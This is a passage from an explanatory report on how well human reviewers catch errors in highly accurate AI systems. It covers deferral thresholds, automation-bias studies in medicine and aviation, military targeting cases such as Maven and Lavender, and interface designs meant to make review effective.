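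Abstaining can also widen gaps between groups of patients. Suppose a tool is right for 96% of 9,000 patients in a majority group and 86% of 1,000 in a minority group, which makes it 95% accurate overall. After the builders add a threshold, it answers 8,500 majority cases with 85 errors and 500 minority cases with 75 errors. Overall accuracy on answered cases rises to 98.2%, but accuracy for the minority falls from 86% to 85%. Half of the minority patients also have to wait for a person, compared with 6% of the majority.

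*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this kind of widening in real models and noted that it is easy to overlook because average accuracy improves. Abstaining worked well for models that were already equally accurate across groups. Builders can set a separate threshold for each group, but that may lengthen the wait for the group that already waits most. Whether waiting is a disadvantage depends on how long it lasts and whether the person who reviews the case does better than the machine.

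### Setting the threshold when staff are limited

With a fixed threshold, the number of deferrals varies. If a service defers 200 cases a day and its staff can review 150, the backlog after ten days is 500 cases, more than three days' work. Staffing for the average number of deferrals is not enough, because a busy week can create a queue that lasts long afterwards.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms commonly send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. This overloads reviewers on busy days and leaves them idle on quiet days, when they could have prevented some of the machine's mistakes. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post for review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine outweighs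 the delay that reviewing it would cause to other posts.

Saketos and colleagues derive a similar rule, in which the system defers when its chance of being right is below:

1 − M / E

E is the loss from a wrong answer, and M is the loss from one more review, including the delay to later cases. This is Chow's rule, except that c changes with the queue. If E is 100 and M is 2 when nobody is waiting, the system defers any case where its confidence is below 98%. When a queue raises M to 10, it defers only those below 90%. The researchers assumed that experts are always right, and they tested the model on mathematics and medical exam questions, not in a working hospital.

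Managers with a fixed number of reviewers can move the threshold for human review as the workload changes. This is sensible when delay and error do similar harm, but dangerous for a system with a 99.9% target, because the machine would decide its least certain cases on the busiest days.

| Choice | What it protects | What suffers on a busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold fixed and let cases queue | Accuracy | Waiting time |
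| Review a fixed number of the least certain cases each day | Workload | Accuracy |
| Move the threshold with the queue | The balance between errors and delay | Some accuracy and some waiting time |
| Keep the threshold fixed and give the overflow a safe default | Accuracy and workload | Resources, such as ambulances sent needlessly |

For irreversible actions, the safe default is usually best where one exists. An ambulance service, for example, can send an ambulance to every caller not cleared by the tool or a clinician. Without a safe default, a service has to accept queues, hire more reviewers or take fewer cases. With capacity for 2,000 reviews, the system in the first table can handle 10,000 cases at 99% accuracy. At 99.9% it defers 60% of cases, so the same staff could support only about 3,300 cases.

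Within any of these arrangements, reviewers should see cases in order of expected harm, not just uncertainty. A 10% chance of an error that does 1 unit of harm matters less than a 1% chance of one that does 50. Managers also have to set aside time for the random checks before they fix the threshold, or other cases will take up that time on busy days.

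## What people do with advice that is almost always right

If a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors leaves 0.1% of cases wrong, while one who catches 30% leaves 0.7% wrong.

A reviewer's own accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the machine's errors the reviewer will catch. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and a doctor working alone is wrong in 5%. Multiplying these rates to predict one error in 2,000 cases is valid only if the two sets of errors are independent. But the same cases are often hard for both, as with separately written programs, and seeing the machine's answer can also change the doctor's.

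A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology illustrates that the same cases can be hard for both the AI and the people checking it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings and that the pathologists got only 26 of those right, a catch rate of 22%. In 93 readings they gave the same wrong answer as the AI, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong when they read the case without AI. The AI therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times.

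### Why reliable machines are hard to check

People watch a machine less closely when they can depend on it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all of them, so the faults were easy to see for anyone who looked. It was reasonable for the volunteers with other tasks to turn their limited attention to them, and most reviewers also have other tasks.

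Rarity also makes errors harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that much of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were probably hasty key presses. Still, a machine that is 99.9% accurate errs in only 0.1% of cases, a tenth of the lowest rate at which tools appeared in the 2005 experiment.

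A machine's answer can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of UN members that were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A good machine's recommendation is far more informative than the wheel, so moving towards it is usually right. This makes the habit hard to drop when the machine is wrong.

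Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both forms of automation bias in a flight simulation. Volunteers with an automated aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while volunteers without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, volunteers followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right. The volunteers were students, though, and professionals might have been harder to mislead.

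### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

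| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists caught more of the wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group missed more than half. On average, the 27 radiologists caught about 27%. If users caught the same share of errors from a machine that is wrong in 1% of cases, 0.73% of cases would still go wrong.

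That condition may well not hold. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the mammogram study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures to practice, because the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a near-certain system would be. And because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

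A smaller study from the University of Nottingham includes that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. A hospital that used unaided readings to estimate sensitivity in such cases would therefore have expected almost twice the real figure.

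Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at the missed cancers slightly less often and more briefly when they had the tool. In cases that the tool wrongly flagged, readers did better with it. Specificity rose from 21% to 39%, perhaps because the mark made them examine a suspicious area more carefully and dismiss it. The researchers called this a pilot study, and two-thirds of the cases contained cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

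False alarms did mislead inexperienced readers in another study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as clear, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear both with and without AI. For experts, a tool's misses may be more dangerous than its false alarms, because a false alarm gives them a specific spot to check.

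### Doctors and language models

Language models can explain and defend their answers, which might help doctors judge those answers, but the first results were disappointing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with access to the model scored 76% and those without 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

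Later trials found more benefit. In one by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than those without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

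In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model tool that cites its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published figures imply that CORA was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources, so the 46 doctors might have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

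Before deciding, each doctor judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. That judgement made a large difference to what they did next.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

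Looking at the sources was generally useful, because CORA was right much more often when doctors found support for its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the doctors who had started out right switched to it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Even so, checking a claim against its source is a weaker safeguard if the reader already knows what the source is supposed to show.

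Explaining the advice has also had mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

### Alerts that people ignore

People can also trust a machine too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of this "algorithmic aversion" as well as automation bias.

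The best-known example is from an emergency service in Copenhagen, where Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that the software processed 169,049 calls over 16 months, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests. The software recognised 85% of these, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

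A computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert for each suspected cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests with alerts (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without them (90.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes with or without alerts. If dispatchers had acted on every alert as soon as it appeared, they would have recognised all 318 arrests, about 20 seconds sooner on average.

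The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, since 82% of the alerts they saw were false. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool also did not explain its predictions. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. A service that considers early recognition of an arrest worth 28 needless journeys should want its dispatchers to act on every alert.

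However, the trial does not show that the alerts were useless. The researchers chose its size to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The baseline was high partly because the trial included only arrests the software had recognised, which were probably easier for people to recognise too.

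### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and thinks cancer is 90% likely, and an AI also estimates 90%. If the chance of cancer was 50% beforehand and the two estimates rest on independent evidence, their odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, its estimate adds nothing and the chance is still 90%. Treating overlapping evidence as new is a mistake called correlation neglect.

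Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, published a mathematical model of this mistake in November. A worker has to make a yes-or-no decision after seeing an AI's advice. The worker's evidence and the AI's evidence each have a log-odds value, ℓ_H and ℓ_A, which is positive if the evidence favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so a worker who ignores any overlap answers "yes" when this sum is positive:

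ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

Here β is the worker's trust in the AI. At β = 1 the worker takes the AI's evidence at face value, and below 1 the worker discounts it. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. λ doesn't appear in the sum because this worker ignores the overlap, but it affects how often the answer is right.

The formulas can be applied to a doctor who is right 99% of the time without help, receives advice from an AI that is right 91% of the time, and trusts the AI fully (β = 1).

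| Share of the AI's evidence the doctor already has | Errors if the doctor allows for the overlap | Errors if the doctor ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Half | 0.76% | 0.81% |
| All | 1.00% | 1.41% |

Advice from a weaker AI can be very useful if it rests on evidence the doctor doesn't have. If the AI merely repeats part of what the doctor knows, a rational doctor would ignore it. A doctor who instead counts that evidence twice makes 41% more errors than without the AI.

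In the model, advice can make a worker who neglects overlap less accurate only if the AI is weak enough compared with the worker and the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the weight the worker gives the AI's evidence. This threshold is 50% for a worker who fully trusts the AI and 75% for one who gives its evidence half weight. Some distrust therefore protects against redundant advice, but it wastes good advice from a strong AI. Once the AI is strong enough, it is more accurate alone than when paired with a worker who neglects overlap. A fully rational worker would never make the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

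Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the 2,199 answers they analysed, accuracy rose from 61% before workers saw AI advice to 82% afterwards. Workers paired with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o reached alone. With a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, workers reached 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, too close to distinguish.

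The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the model's recommended weight. At that weight, someone with no opinion of their own would treat 90% confidence as roughly 65%. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy to 87.7%. The same kind of rule made results slightly worse with the smaller model, probably because workers could read the model's reasoning and spot mistakes that the rule could not detect.

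The data provide much more evidence about distrust than about correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller model, far below the level at which advice does harm. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored overlap completely, but could not tell how well they allowed for it. Overlap may be much higher between radiologists and an AI trained on radiologists' own labels, so it is worth testing directly whether advice does harm in that setting.

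### Losing the skill to disagree

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, but professionals use a tool for years and may lose the skills they need to notice its errors. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

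The researchers interpreted this as a sign that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive or less skilled without it. Critics pointed out that the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been tired. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill.

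The critics can also point out that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so something other than lost skill, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment cannot account for fatigue. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with or without AI, then tested them all on the same recordings, would be much more convincing.

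Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with its automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Reviewers rely heavily on this second group of skills to notice when a machine is wrong.

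Loss of human skill could also cancel out improvements in the machine. If the machine's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while the share of those errors that people catch falls from 60% to 20%, the share of cases that go wrong stays at 0.4%. Human and machine together would look as safe as before, but people would do much worse on a day when the machine was unavailable.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

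Over-reliance in war is often reported but rarely measured. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that military personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Keating also sees automation bias in the false report about the Chinese ship.

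Shabibi (2026) tried to use strike records instead in *Maven's dawn*, a November 2026 investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. It examined US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

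| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the increase in strikes even if it made none of them less accurate.

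Other changes could explain both increases. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The rule change came about nine months before Maven, so the pre-Maven period already includes some strikes under the looser rules.

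A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. Researchers would learn more by comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes made without it in the same months, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The investigation weakens the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, because its figures show no sign of an improvement. It does not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, and it cannot show whether the people approving them trusted the software too much.

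Palantir, the company behind the current Maven system, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The software has also changed a lot since then. Bot Mutiny cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the military trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video it had recorded there.

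A strike in Syria shows more clearly how such software can influence a decision. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home, which the US military disputed. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge during the raid whether it was a threat.

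### When people and machines do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Both express results in standard deviations, so a score of +0.5 means an improvement of half the typical spread between participants.

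| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. Results vary widely between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but underperformed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, the finding that pairs do worse than the better of the two comes from only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

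Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, which was worse than letting the AI decide.

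The better the machine, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the machine's error rate is e, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if:

catch rate × e > share of good recommendations rejected × (1 − e)

For a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, the limits are as follows.

| Machine's error rate | Good recommendations the reviewer can reject before doing more harm than good |
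|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 330 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,330 |

These limits apply when wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections are equally harmful. If a wrongful approval does nine times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the reviewer in the middle row can reject at most 1 good recommendation in 37. A reviewer whose job is to be sceptical still needs considerable restraint to stay within that limit.

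Kong and colleagues' model implies that a reviewer is more likely to stay within the limits when they have evidence that the machine lacks. Dividing the work can also help. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the 2024 analysis found no significant effect and included only three experiments that had fixed the division in advance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 2024 studies and found that pairs tended to do better when people learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so the feedback may not have caused the gains. The findings also suggest a difficulty for military command, where feedback is often missing.

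Nearly all of this research uses tasks with a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that measuring whether people trust AI the right amount makes sense only for such well-defined decisions. In their example, an AI tool correctly tells a hiker which of two paths is shorter, but that path has no shelter from a coming storm, and following the advice leads to an injury. An experiment that scored only whether the hiker accepted correct advice would count refusing it as a mistake.

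## Making human review effective

Reviewers can stop a wrong recommendation only if they have time to examine it, information the machine did not use, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse it and no reason to fear refusing. An organisation should test for each of these before it counts the reviewer as a safeguard.

| What a reviewer needs | A practical test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
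| Time | Let experts check a sample of recommendations without a time limit | They take much longer than reviewers have |
| Independent information | Give experts some wrong recommendations and only the material available to reviewers | The experts cannot find the errors either |
| Competence | Have reviewers decide some cases without the machine | They do badly on the kinds of case the machine gets wrong |
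| Authority to refuse | Refuse a recommendation in a drill | The action goes ahead anyway |
| No penalty for refusing | Survey reviewers anonymously, and compare the appraisals of those who refuse often and rarely | Reviewers say they approve when in doubt |

Each of these conditions can hold most of the time and the reviewer can still miss most errors. Suppose the available material is enough to expose 80% of the machine's errors. The reviewer looks at it in 70% of those cases, recognises the error in 80% of the cases where they look, and refuses the recommendation in 90% of the cases where they recognise the error. The reviewer then catches 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%, of the machine's errors. Training that made recognition perfect would raise this only to about 50%.

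Penalties for refusing are often informal. Everyone can see the delay when a reviewer refuses a good recommendation, but a reviewer who approves a bad one can blame the machine. Many organisations make this worse by asking for written reasons only for refusals. They could also ask for reasons for a random share of approvals. The authority of people above the reviewer matters too. Before the Minab strike, senior commanders could bypass the database's warnings.

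### Minutes per recommendation

Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes a day between them. If the system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, each one gets 4.8 minutes, or less once the reviewers take breaks. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, they can check only 400. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, produce fewer recommendations or divide the time unevenly. For example, spending two minutes on each of 900 routine recommendations would leave 30 minutes for each of the 100 that could do the most harm.

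Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case of very short reviews. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes the original report in *+972*, in which an unnamed source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person Lavender had marked was male. The list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point (Meyer, 2024, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*). Ten reviewers working eight-hour days could get through 37,000 names in less than three days at 20 seconds each, but would need 37 days at 4.8 minutes each.

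Extra time would not have helped if reviewers had used it only to check again that the target was male. If Lavender's reported error rate of about 10% means that a tenth of the people on the list were not militants, the list included up to 3,700 such people. Checking their sex could have removed the women but none of the men.

The IDF, Israel's army, rejected this account. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each target.

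Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. The sources and the army disagree about what Lavender is, but their accounts of the reviews do not necessarily conflict, because staff under pressure may skip an examination that a directive requires. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and which sources they opened could settle much of the dispute. Any organisation that relies on human review should keep such records.

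### Making people think before they accept

Even with enough time, people may glance at a recommendation and accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to prevent this. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

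The 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
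| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong about a meal, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so waiting 30 seconds may help as much as deciding first, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

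Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forced thinking also made people reject some good advice. The averages imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop could be due to chance, but a drop that size would matter a great deal with a more accurate machine. If the same changes applied to 1,000 recommendations from a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, forced thinking would prevent about two mistakes and cause about 50. Forced thinking would then be worthwhile only if approving a bad recommendation did at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true of a missile strike, but probably not of a choice between two ambulances.

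When the advice was wrong, people tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an interface works. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study in which 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. In that study, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

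The designs also take time. A 30-second pause on each of 1,000 daily recommendations adds up to more than eight hours, or the working day of one of the ten reviewers. Having reviewers decide every case before they see the recommendation takes longer still, and removes much of the benefit of having the machine. A faster option is to require a first decision only for irreversible actions and a random sample of the rest. The recorded first decisions would also show how accurate reviewers are without help, and whether they make the same mistakes as the machine.

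### What to put on the screen

Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A route drawn on a map meets this condition, because a dispatcher can see at a glance whether it crosses a closed bridge. A paragraph on why a patient probably has sepsis may not meet it, because the doctor would have to repeat most of the diagnosis to check it.

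Directing reviewers' attention to a plan's assumptions seems to help them find errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in plans and drafts that AI had written for them. They were most accurate with a design that focused on the plan's assumptions, which beat a design that posed what-if questions by a clear margin. The what-if design scored slightly lower than no intervention. Adding prompts to think therefore doesn't always help, and the wording of the prompt matters.

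Showing several possible answers may encourage comparison but does not reliably expose mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which confidence was low, some of them with "top-2" assistance from an AI. With this assistance, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right and by about 5 points on the 76 it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

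Developers can show a language model's uncertainty for a whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these displays with no uncertainty display. In the study, 192 people without medical jobs received eight difficult medical questions, along with AI answers that were right half the time. They could follow links or search the web before deciding.

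Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. When shown uncertainty for each reasoning step, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web less. They seem to have judged the answer by the AI's own argument instead of looking for outside evidence. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

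The word display used the model's internal probabilities, while the other two used figures the model stated, so the displays differed in more than their level of detail. The figures may also have been poor, since language models are often overconfident, and better estimates might have helped more. Even so, a detailed display can reduce the outside checking that reviewers are supposed to do. Builders should measure whether people open independent sources as well as whether they understand the display.

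Another approach is to warn users about a system's weaknesses before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, introduced 418 members of the British public to an AI that classifies skin lesions. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, both kinds, or no examples. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions.

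Only the warning affected how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance, and only on some measures. The match did not improve over the 15 cases. The set of cases people received explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched performance, and the introductions explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they learn beforehand.

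Part of that gap is probably arithmetic. If everyone trusts an AI at 70%, people will look better calibrated on a set where it is 70% accurate than on one where it is 50% accurate, even if nobody has noticed the difference. Which set people received explained only about 6% of the variation in their trust. The study also measured ratings rather than decisions, and it gives little support to the idea that a warning in a training course will help people catch errors months later. A warning given when it applies, such as "this image is blurred, and the system often fails on blurred images", might work better, but the study did not test one.

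The most useful confidence display for training may not be the most accurate one. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. After practising with the right answers, they saw predictions from a model that was 94% accurate. One group saw probabilities that understated the model's accuracy, another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted labels. All three groups then judged new images without the AI.

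Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups, so the cautious display gave no noticeable advantage in recognising blasts. People who saw it probably learned to make less extreme estimates in general. Novices tend to be too certain, and seeing the probabilities from a very accurate, well-calibrated model does not correct this, because those probabilities are almost always near-certain.

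A display that understates the model's confidence may be useful in training, but it can cause errors in live decisions. If an action requires 99% confidence and the screen shows 90% for a recommendation that deserves 99.5%, the reviewer will wrongly reject it.

### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

In the designs so far, a person judges the machine's advice. AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, instead has a language model check clinical officers' notes in the background while they make their own decisions. These officers have three years' training and a year's internship. In a case reported by Michigan Public (2026), one officer said the tool helped her detect an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

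The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate problem and a red alert for a serious one. The officer may ignore the bell but has to acknowledge the alert before continuing. After that, the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much a tool that checks clinical notes had to be adjusted. Early versions raised red alerts when the notes lacked details of a patient's history that officers in busy clinics could not realistically record, so the team relaxed the threshold. Without a green tick, officers waited in case an alert was coming. Checking the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory was too late, because by then the officer had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it.

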